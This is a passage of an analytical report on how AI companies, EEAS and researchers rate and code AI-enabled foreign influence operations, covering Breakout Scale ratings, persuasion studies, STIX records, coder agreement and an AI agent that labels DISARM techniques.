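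Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report. The last column below applies Nimmo's original definitions to the evidence Anthropic published.

| Operation | Anthropic's rating | Main reason given | Nimmo's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily broadcasts; Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the material | Four, if the local outlets were independent |
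| Three Iranian institutions | Three | Sympathetic channels shared the material on several platforms | Two, unless those channels acted independently |
| Bangladeshi pipeline | Three | Matching videos on several channels and platforms | Two |
| UAE-linked operation | Three | Activity on several platforms | Two |
| LKM newsrooms | Two | Own sites and accounts, with no breakout | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Two | Several platforms, with no breakout | Two |
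| Exiled Iranian opposition | Two | Own media and amplifier accounts on several platforms | Two |
| Kenyan tweets | One | One platform, with no real audience | One |
| Russian state-media desks | None | None | Hard to apply |

The Bangladeshi and Malaysian ratings are hard to reconcile. Both operations used several platforms, and Anthropic didn't find that either one's material had spread to genuine communities. It reports "no evidence that the content reached a wider audience" beyond the Bangladeshi accounts, which is close to the definition of Category Two. Anthropic couldn't identify every channel that published the videos, so some may have belonged to outsiders who picked them up. That would justify a Category Three rating, but Anthropic doesn't make that argument.

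The explanation for the UAE rating has a similar problem. Anthropic writes that a higher category would require broad public attention or an effect on policy. But Category Three already requires genuine spread, and Anthropic's evidence is that the operation ran on several platforms. In the Iranian case, channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards shared the material. The operation also paid for promotion across more than 100 channels, so an analyst can't assume that the channels chose to share it.

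Operations that own broadcasters are also hard to rate consistently. Radio Lengo Songo was the Russian operation's own outlet, so its broadcasts were an insertion point, and only the local news outlets could provide a breakout. The exiled Iranian opposition also had its own broadcasters, but Anthropic gave it a Two because it distributed material through its own media. The two cases may deserve different ratings, but a broadcast on an operation's own station should count the same way in both.

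Anthropic does not rate the Russian state-media case, although it confirms that at least some of the material went on air. It also says the widest genuine reach in its cases came through state media. Nimmo's scale was intended to cover official government communications too, but it tracks how content spreads from where it first appears, and a television channel may start with a million viewers. A programme that nobody repeated elsewhere could get a low rating despite its large audience.

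Six of Anthropic's eight rated cases would be Category Two under a strict reading of the original definitions, unless the company had further evidence of spread. Anthropic summarises the scale as measuring "cross-platform migration and reach", which may explain why it gave a Category Three rating to operations that were merely present on several platforms.

### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

OpenAI's ratings for 2026 range from One to Five. The lowest was for a campaign, probably from China, whose operators posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports no evidence of "meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", and press reports put the rating at Category One. But OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes posts on multiple social media platforms, which would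 make it a Two on Nimmo's definitions.

OpenAI placed the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three. According to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, most posts got few views, but there were some signs that the material had reached genuine audiences. "Low end" is a sensible qualification, though the scale doesn't officially subdivide its categories.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) disclosed two operations with much higher ratings. OpenAI rated Dark Clark, a Russian operation, Category Five, its first at that level. Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation, got a Four for its articles and a Two for its social media comments, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports. The separate ratings are useful because a single Four would have hidden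 the failure of the comments.

The Iranian operators pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026) reports that NBC News counted at least 21 articles in Middle East Monitor, a British site. Another invented journalist posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can publish without prior review.

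A Four is generous for these articles. Nimmo defines traditional media as organisations whose main business isn't online, such as newspapers and television stations. That seems too narrow now that many serious news organisations publish only online, but posting in an open community section is still closer to opening a social media account than to persuading an editor. The articles also drew few comments or reactions (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). Some may have had fewer readers than the Stop News video had viewers, although Stop News is only a Two.

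Bot Mutiny also reports OpenAI's observation that, of the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, because outlets already have readers. But if "further" means a higher category, the finding is partly true by definition, since media coverage puts an operation in Category Four.

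### What Dark Clark's operators told their bosses

Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unidentified superior, so OpenAI could compare the claims in those reports with what it could find in public.

In one report, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had impersonated an education authority in Lima, Peru, by email and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, and according to NPR, the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

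The operators also claimed to run a think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. The center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI believes the operators did control it, because their reports discussed wages, hiring and dismissals. The researchers they employed seem to have worked in good faith, much like PeaceData's freelance writers.

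Other claims were false. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and they had an obvious reason to exaggerate to a superior. OpenAI warns that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

| What the operators claimed or did | What outsiders could confirm | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Told schools to hold events about Bandera | At least one event, press coverage and a politician's reaction | That the false email caused the event |
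| Ran a research centre | Signs of control over its pay and staffing | Whether its research changed anyone's views |
| Released false audio saying Bolivia was about to cut off water to La Paz | An official denial | How many people heard it or believed it |
| Took credit for other events | No involvement by the operators | Why they claimed it |

Official denials and fact-checks show that somebody in authority had noticed a story. Johnson treats them as signs that the story had grown too big to ignore, but a government may deny a rumour about water supplies while it is still small, to stop it growing.

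Category Five fits the politician's reaction. Six is also arguable, because a school event is a concrete action and Nimmo gave a Six to the sparsely attended Houston rallies. But the evidence linking the email to the event is mainly the operators' own claim, so OpenAI's more cautious rating is easier to defend.

### What it would take to show an effect

To show that an operation changed what people believed or did, a researcher needs to know who saw its material, find similar people who didn't, and measure both groups' beliefs or behaviour before and after.

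In an invented example, a pollster finds that 60 percent of residents who saw the fake fishermen's posts oppose the port, compared with 50 percent of those who didn't. The posts may not have caused this gap, because people who follow fishing pages probably disliked the port already. A survey from before the campaign could show this.

| Residents | Opposed before | Opposed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
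| Saw the posts | 58% | 60% | +2 points |
| Did not see the posts | 48% | 50% | +2 points |

Opposition rose by the same amount in both groups, so this comparison provides no evidence that the posts caused the rise. Something else, such as a report on construction costs, may have increased opposition in both groups. The comparison also assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the campaign. Researchers can avoid that assumption by running an experiment in which they randomly choose who sees the posts.

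Investigators rarely have any of this. They usually find an operation when it is already running, so they have no earlier survey, and platforms hold the exposure data. They may not even know what the operators would count as success. Nimmo points out that the Houston operators might have been pleased with the turnout or disappointed by the lack of violence.

### Evidence from real feeds and from experiments

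The best field evidence concerns the Internet Research Agency's campaign on Twitter. The agency also used Facebook, which estimated that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen the agency's material there between 2015 and 2017. That estimate does not measure how much each person saw or whether it changed their views.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied both reach and effect in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans more than once during the 2016 election campaign and linked their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and people who strongly identified as Republicans saw the most. Posts from ordinary news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship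 between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is strong evidence against a large effect from those Twitter accounts. It doesn't rule out a small one, and the study didn't cover Facebook or the stolen Democratic emails, which got far more news coverage. But it shows that a large audience figure can be misleading when most of the exposure goes to a few people who probably agree already.

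Experiments show that propaganda can persuade people who read it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran, along with articles on the same subjects written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020. Among 8,221 Americans, 24.4 percent of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim. Agreement was 47.4 percent among readers of the original articles and nearly as high, at 43.5 percent, among readers of the GPT-3 versions.

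In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked site that had adopted AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the change. In a survey experiment, the newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, but the study didn't measure the site's effect on its actual readers.

Conversation may persuade people more than articles do. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss experiments on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in which chatbots changed people's preferences between candidates. Lin, Rand and colleagues published the main results in *Nature* in December 2025. In a study of more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

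These results don't predict the effect of real operations, because researchers recruit people to read the article or talk to the chatbot, while an operator has to find an audience. Most of LKM's articles found hardly any. If an article raises agreement by 19 points and 200 people read it, about 38 more people agree immediately afterwards. They may later forget the article or see a better argument.

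The experiments suggest that some of the more worrying cases can get a low Breakout rating. The AI agent that posed as a real Iranian activist had a tiny audience, but its private conversations combined the persuasive power of dialogue with people's trust in somebody they knew. The UAE-linked operator wrote testimony meant for diplomats, another small audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for others. This criticism seems right, and analysts could address it by recording who received the material as well as how far it spread.

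A study can also show that AI-generated text is convincing without showing that it changes readers' opinions. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a study in which AI-generated election disinformation passed for human journalism in more than half of the cases tested, but readers can mistake an article for journalism and still disagree with it.

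In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, writes that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The claim about quantity is well supported, while the claim about quality is more contested. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) write in *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report on "AI slop", that researchers had expected more sophisticated and deceptive operations, but the case studies showed gains in speed and scale.

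Bogus Bylines is some evidence that quality has improved since then. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and co-wrote the study of the Russia-linked site, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. Better writing can therefore increase an operation's reach by getting its articles past editors, whether or not those articles persuade readers.

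### Do investigators exaggerate weak operations?

As Colley warned about takedowns, publicity can give a weak operation attention it would not otherwise get. Nimmo notes that even hostile coverage can help operators, and that the Islamic State owed much of its reputation for skill online to articles attacking it. Hostile coverage can also raise an operation's rating, because a newspaper report counts whatever its tone. Analysts should therefore exclude coverage of an operation's exposure from its rating. Otherwise, a company could raise a failed campaign to Category Four by issuing a press release about it.

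Coverage of the data-centre campaign shows how easily an attempt can be reported as an effect. OpenAI wrote that the campaign mattered "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion", but because it showed Chinese operators testing messages against AI infrastructure. SlashGear headlined its article *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. Many Americans had their own reasons to object to data centres, as OpenAI acknowledged, and a headline like that makes it easier to dismiss them as dupes. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in building data centres, which is a good reason to publish the campaign's rating prominently.

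Fear of influence operations may create more of them. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, described this on the Lawfare podcast as a "weird constructivist feedback loop". He thinks collective fear of these operations is one reason so many contractors are in the business. A contractor can use alarming press coverage to sell its services to clients, even if no voter changed their mind.

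Low reach may be a sign that an operation was stopped early. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. This is believable for the Malaysian platform, because the domain for its fake news site was registered on May 10, 2026, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions only up to August. The site therefore had less than four months to find readers.

Early disruption explains other cases poorly. LKM had published thousands of articles before Anthropic stopped it. Stop News was still running a year after it was first exposed, but had only 172 followers on X. Its operators had time, several AI tools and a professional marketing company, so early disruption can't be the main reason they failed. The operations that reached real audiences mostly did so through broadcasters, news outlets or politicians who already had them.

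Investigators could test the early-disruption explanation by publishing how long each operation had been running when they stopped it. If early disruption keeps ratings low, operations that ran longer should have higher ratings. OpenAI's 30 cases might be enough for a first attempt, provided it rated them all by the same definitions.

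## Are the labels consistent enough to share, count and automate?

OpenAI could rate its 30 operations by one set of definitions because it holds all the cases. Technique labels are usually shared between organisations. One codes an incident, another imports the record, and a third adds it to a yearly total. The later users have to assume that the first analyst meant the same thing by "Use Fake Experts" as they do. The software for exchanging labels already works, but researchers have hardly studied whether different analysts would choose the same labels for the same incident.

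### From a web form to a shared record

STIX stores threat intelligence as objects joined by links, so one organisation's software can read another's records without anyone retyping them. *DISINFOX* (Sánchez González, Pastor Galindo and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2025) presents an open-source platform that produces STIX records of influence operations. An analyst first has to identify the incident and its DISARM techniques, then enter the techniques in a form with the incident's name, description, date, target countries and threat actors.

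DISINFOX turns these entries into four kinds of object. The incident becomes an "intrusion set", the actor a "threat actor", the country a "location" and each technique an "attack pattern". The software copies the attack patterns from a ready-made file of DISARM's catalogue, then links the incident to the other objects.

The worked example is a Russian campaign from April 2022, when the Kremlin claimed that Ukraine had staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. In shortened form, the record looks like this:

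```
intrusion set: "Bucha massacre at Ukraine", April 1, 2022
   attributed-to  ->  threat actor:    Russia
   targets        ->  location:        Ukraine
   uses           ->  attack pattern:  Formal Diplomatic Channels
   uses           ->  attack pattern:  Deliver Ads
   uses           ->  (ten or more further attack patterns)
```

Other programs can request new records from DISINFOX automatically. Sánchez González and colleagues tested this with OpenCTI, a popular open-source platform for threat intelligence, which imported more than 100 incidents without conversion. OpenCTI can show an incident's techniques on the DISARM matrix and store the incident alongside an organisation's cyberattack records. An analyst can then search for other incidents with the same technique or target.

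### What the record leaves out

Someone who receives the Bucha record learns that Russia used "Deliver Ads", but not which advertisements, who found them or how sure the analyst was. STIX has a field for confidence, but DISINFOX's form has no place to enter it. The record also doesn't show whether diplomats started the story or repeated one that was already circulating.

The false claim appears only in the free-text description. The incident's name refers to the massacre, not the lie about it, so someone scanning a list of names could easily misunderstand what the record covers. Software searching for other campaigns that made the same claim would have to interpret the descriptions.

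The "targets" link is ambiguous too. Sánchez González and colleagues listed Ukraine as the target because the false claims were about Ukraine, but the intended audience may have been in Russia or western Europe. EEAS faces the same problem when it counts incidents by country. It recorded 94 incidents against Moldova in 2025. But it also says that stories attacking the Moldovan and Armenian leaders often appeared in Western European languages, apparently to reach people well beyond those countries' voters.

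An "attributed-to" link to "Russia" could refer to a ministry, a contractor or a state broadcaster. OpenCTI can also display the record as a Diamond Model, but the infrastructure corner is empty for the Bucha incident because the form has no field for domains or accounts. An investigator looking for related incidents would have no technical data to start from.

Using "intrusion set" for a single incident is a less obvious problem. In STIX, the term normally means activity over time that seems to come from one adversary, much like EEAS's information manipulation sets. An organisation that counts intrusion sets from several sources could therefore give one false story the same weight as an operation that ran for years.

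Most of these losses come from DISINFOX's form, not from STIX, which has objects for infrastructure and for one analyst's opinion of another's record. Busy analysts are more likely to complete a short form, but a confidence rating and a link to the evidence for each technique would be worth the extra time.

### How EEAS gets to 27 percent

EEAS encodes all its incidents in STIX and publishes totals each year. In its March 2026 report, EEAS found that 147 of the 540 incidents in 2025 (27 percent) "involved AI-related TTPs", up from 41 in 2024.

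EEAS seems to count any incident in which AI played a part. It doesn't list the techniques it treats as AI-related, though elsewhere it describes the cases as using AI tools "to produce or distribute content". Under that description, an incident with one AI-generated logo counts as much as one in which AI wrote every article.

Without a list of the codes EEAS counted as AI-related, it is hard to tell how borderline cases were classified. Paperwall, a Chinese-aligned network of fake news sites, added 108 domains and published poor translations within hours of the originals. EEAS saw signs of automation but no clear evidence that a large language model produced the translations. DISARM has a code for machine translation, so Paperwall's incidents would count as AI-related if EEAS included that code, but might not otherwise.

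A count also depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. EEAS defines an incident as an action by one or more threat actors, with specific objectives and an intent to deceive, and says that several related incidents can form a campaign. This leaves much to judgement. Operation Overload published more than 700 videos in 2025, more than the total number of incidents EEAS counted from all sources, so EEAS must have grouped many of the videos together or left them out.

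### One campaign, four answers

The port campaign shows how much these decisions can change a result. Suppose the contractor publishes 20 false stories, four a week for five weeks. Four of the stories have AI-generated pictures, each in a different week. The contractor also uses AI to translate ten of the stories, including the four with AI-generated pictures.

| What the monitoring team does | Incidents | Incidents with AI | Share |
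|---|---|---|---|
| Finds half the stories, counts each one and checks only the pictures | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Finds all the stories, counts each one and checks only the pictures | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Finds all the stories, counts each week as one incident and checks only the pictures | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Finds all the stories, counts each one and checks the pictures and the text | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The contractor did the same thing in every row. Hiring a second analyst doubled the number of incidents recorded, grouping stories by week quadrupled AI's share, and checking the text raised the number of AI incidents from four to ten. Grouping has such a large effect because a single AI-generated picture makes the whole week count as an AI incident.

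EEAS's figure is good evidence that its analysts found AI much more often in 2025 than in 2024. Operators probably did use AI more, since EEAS also describes specific changes in their methods, such as moving from generic computer voices to clones of real people's voices. But the figures don't show how much of the rise came from operators and how much from analysts looking harder. They also don't support the foreword's claim that AI use has "increased exponentially", because two yearly totals are not enough to tell exponential growth from any other kind.

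Access to data also affects the totals. EEAS found 88 percent of its recorded material on X, which it attributes partly to easier access to X's data. If X restricted that access, the count would probably fall even if operators changed nothing. The sample is also small compared with what some networks produce. EEAS recorded about 43,000 pieces of content in the whole year, while one network, Portal Kombat, published about 10,000 articles a day.

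### Maps and motives

EEAS also uses its pooled records to map the channels involved. It links two channels when they appear in the same incident, and treats a dense cluster of links as a sign of frequent coordination. Incident boundaries affect this map even more than they affect the totals. An incident with ten channels produces 45 links, one for each pair, so two such incidents with no channels in common produce 90. If an analyst records them as one incident with 20 channels, the map has 190 links. A cluster can therefore look more coordinated because the analyst grouped the evidence more broadly.

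Another chart compares the objectives of Russia and China. EEAS concludes that Russia tends to distort information and widen social divisions, while China tends to dismiss criticism as biased. These DISARM labels describe what an operator hoped to achieve, which outsiders usually have to infer. The results for China are also based on only about 32 incidents, the 6 percent of the total that EEAS attributed to China. The conclusion may well be correct, but it is less well supported than a count of cloned websites would be.

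EEAS could make its figures much easier to interpret by publishing its list of AI-related techniques and its rule for separating incidents. If it also released the STIX records, outsiders could apply one rule to both years and check whether the rise remained. Structured records have this advantage over written reports, which don't allow such a recount.

### Would two analysts choose the same label?

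The port campaign example assumes that every analyst recognises an AI-generated picture and codes it the same way. Researchers test assumptions like this by having two people label the same evidence separately, then comparing the results.

The simplest measure of consistency is the percentage of decisions on which two analysts agree, but this can be very misleading for a large catalogue. Suppose each chooses 12 of DISARM's 391 techniques for an incident, with none in common. They disagree about 24 techniques but agree that the other 367 don't apply, so their agreement is 94 percent.

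Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which the analysts agreed, and pₑ is the share on which we would expect them to agree if each had applied the label at random, but as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The two analysts with no labels in common would get a kappa of about −0.03.

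For a less extreme example, suppose two analysts decide whether "Use Fake Experts" applies to each of 100 incidents.

| | Analyst B applies it | Analyst B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A applies it | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Analyst A does not | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two analysts agree on 85 of the 100 incidents, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would apply the label in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 percent of cases and both would reject it in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60 percent, so pₑ is 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. That may be good enough for finding similar cases to read, but it can distort trends. If analyst A coded one year's incidents and analyst B coded the same kind of incidents the next year, the use of fake experts would seem to fall from 25 percent to 20 percent just because the analyst had changed.

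No one seems to have published a measurement of how well analysts agree on DISARM labels. In the Hybrid CoE test, one person coded one campaign. DISINFOX's 118 sample incidents come from the DISARM repository, from a separate research dataset and from additions by DISINFOX's developers, so some differences between incidents may come from how different people coded them.

Computer security researchers have begun to test how consistently people apply such labels. *CTI-HAL* (2025) presents a set of threat reports that people labelled by hand with ATT&CK techniques. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works with more than two people, and judges the labels reliable. FAU's *TTPs Study* (2025), from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, describes exercises in which computer science students reconstructed attackers' behaviour from digital traces.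 They recognised about 80 percent of the procedures, but there were only 44 participants over three years, and people can recognise what an intruder did without agreeing on its code. The university is also surveying cybersecurity professionals to test how consistently they classify attacks and how much detail they need, as described in FAU's *Study survey*.

These results don't show how consistently analysts apply DISARM. ATT&CK analysts often work from traces of software, while DISARM analysts may have to decide whether someone meant to mislead. Agreement would probably be high for renamed accounts, which can be identified by X's permanent account numbers, and much lower for "Cultivate Ignorant Agents", which caused trouble in the howitzer case. An average across all techniques would hide that difference, so a useful study would report kappa for each technique.

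Analysts can also agree on a label that is wrong. For example, two analysts could both record that the howitzer story had reached the *Financial Times* when it had not.

### An AI agent that does the coding

Coding incidents by hand takes time and expertise, so researchers have tried giving the work to AI. DISINFOX can detect techniques in an uploaded PDF report, though Sánchez González and colleagues don't report how accurate it is. In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (January 2026, updated in March), Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues went further and had an AI agent investigate raw social media data.

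The agent is a single language model, Claude Opus 4.5, that works through the data in rounds:

1. The model describes the dataset, including the number of accounts and the dates, without looking for anything suspicious.
2. It picks a DISARM technique, which can be one it hasn't tried or one related to an earlier promising result.
3. It writes a hypothesis and the database queries to test it. For "flooding the information space", it looks for hours or days with far more comments than usual.
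4. It runs the queries and scores the evidence from 0 to 10, where 7 or more means strong evidence of the technique.
5. It breaks each finding into separate claims, up to three per round.
6. The software turns each claim into a condition, finds every account that meets it, and compares those accounts with a list of known operation accounts.
7. Specialists in influence operations review the claims that pass.

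A claim passes only if it has a clear threshold and a statistically significant result. The odds that a matching account belongs to the operation must also be at least three times the odds for other accounts.

Tseng and colleagues tried this on two datasets. One covers a Chinese campaign on X against Guo Wengui, a businessman and dissident, and uses X's own identification of the accounts involved. The other covers comments on Moldovan political and news channels on Telegram before the 2025 election, where researchers at OpenMinds had checked each suspected bot by hand.

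| | Chinese campaign on X | Russian campaign on Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Known operation accounts | 617 | 584 |
| Other accounts | 157 | 29,713 |
| Posts or comments | 40,863 | 595,814 |
| Claims that passed | 8 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Rounds with at least one passing claim | 5 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Overall, 24 of 84 claims passed, or 29 percent. Half of the 28 rounds passed, a higher rate because one successful claim was enough.

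The reviewers found some of the results useful. In the Chinese data, the agent identified a burst of accounts created in August 2018. Of these, 97 percent were part of the operation, but so were about 80 percent of all the accounts in the dataset. In the Moldovan data, the agent's patterns led to more than 30 accounts that human investigators had missed. The paper's abstract calls these accounts Russian bots, while its results section more cautiously describes their behaviour as consistent with coordinated or automated activity.

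The agent also missed pairs of accounts that repeatedly shared the same posts within minutes of each other, a standard sign of coordination. On Telegram, it overlooked accounts that commented day after day and accounts that repeatedly posted links to the operation's AI-generated videos. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the output can support an investigation but can't replace a person's judgement about each account. The agent is cheap and quick to run, with 15 rounds costing $11.40 and taking about 35 minutes.

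### Finding a bot doesn't confirm the technique

The software checks the agent's claims against a list of accounts that doesn't include DISARM techniques. Suppose the agent finds that accounts posting in bursts are often bots, and labels the behaviour "flooding the information space". The claim passes because the accounts are bots. It would also pass if the agent had labelled the same bursts "Demand Insurmountable Proof". The test can therefore show that a pattern helps to find an operation's accounts, but not that the agent chose the right technique.

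A failed claim doesn't show that the agent was wrong, either. The Chinese dataset draws its ordinary accounts from people who used the same hashtags as the operation on the same days. A correct claim that the operation used those hashtags could fail the test, because the ordinary accounts used them too. The known labels may also be incomplete. If the 30 extra Telegram accounts really are bots, the software would have wrongly counted them as errors.

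Even as a test of finding bots, the required odds ratio of three is fairly low for the Moldovan data, where only 2 percent of accounts are known bots. A hypothetical pattern that matched 25 percent of the bots and 10 percent of everyone else would meet it. But the pattern would flag about 3,100 accounts, of which only 146 are known bots, so about 95 percent of the people flagged would be ordinary users. It could help an investigator decide where to look, but a platform that removed every matching account would harm many ordinary users.

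A proper test of the technique labels would need people to code the same findings without seeing the agent's answers. Researchers could then compare the agent's labels with each person's, and the people's labels with one another's. If two experienced analysts reach a kappa of only 0.57, a label that differs from one analyst's doesn't necessarily mean the agent is wrong.

Tseng and colleagues argue that standardised output would reduce "interpretive drift" between countries. This is plausible, since one model applying one set of instructions should vary less than dozens of national teams. But they don't report repeating an investigation to see whether the agent chose the same techniques, though ten repeats would cost little more than $100. A model could make the same mistake every time, and a consistent mistake is harder to notice in pooled data than a disagreement between analysts. Newer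 models would probably find more patterns, but a better score on this test wouldn't show that their DISARM labels were right.

### Is DISARM ready for practical use?

In *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction*, Cotroneo, Natella and Orbinato of the University of Naples argue that DISARM is "not yet ready for practical deployment". They write that few organisations have adopted or backed it, that most threat-intelligence platforms aren't set up for disinformation, and that DISARM has no standard way to rate an incident's severity.

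The DISARM Foundation doesn't seem to have replied directly. Its March 2026 report presents the framework as a shared language that helps organisations exchange information accurately, a more modest purpose than rating threats.

Users have answered part of the criticism in practice. EEAS encoded 540 incidents in a year, and OpenCTI has a connector that loads the DISARM matrix. DISARM Project's *Techniques* provides the catalogue as a ready-made file for MISP, another widely used sharing platform. Cotroneo and colleagues describe DISINFOX's link to OpenCTI just before making their criticism. The existence of a connector doesn't prove that many security teams use it, and Sánchez González and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept. But the claim about institutional backing was already weak in 2025, because the EU and the United States had adopted DISARM as part of a common standard two years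 earlier.

The objection about severity is accurate but asks for something that technique catalogues don't usually provide. ATT&CK doesn't score its techniques for severity either.

Cotroneo and colleagues also promote their own alternative, which uses language models to extract an article's main actors and claims. They reason that operators can replace a domain more easily than a core story. Their dataset, FakeCTI, links 12,155 articles to 43 campaigns, and their best method matched articles to campaigns with up to 94 percent accuracy. This could fill a gap, because DISARM doesn't record a narrative's claims and DISINFOX records them only as free text.

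Using the same method to identify who runs a new operation would be risky. Software that grouped articles by their claims would probably separate PeaceData from NAEBC, even though the Internet Research Agency ran both, because the sites targeted opposite political sides.
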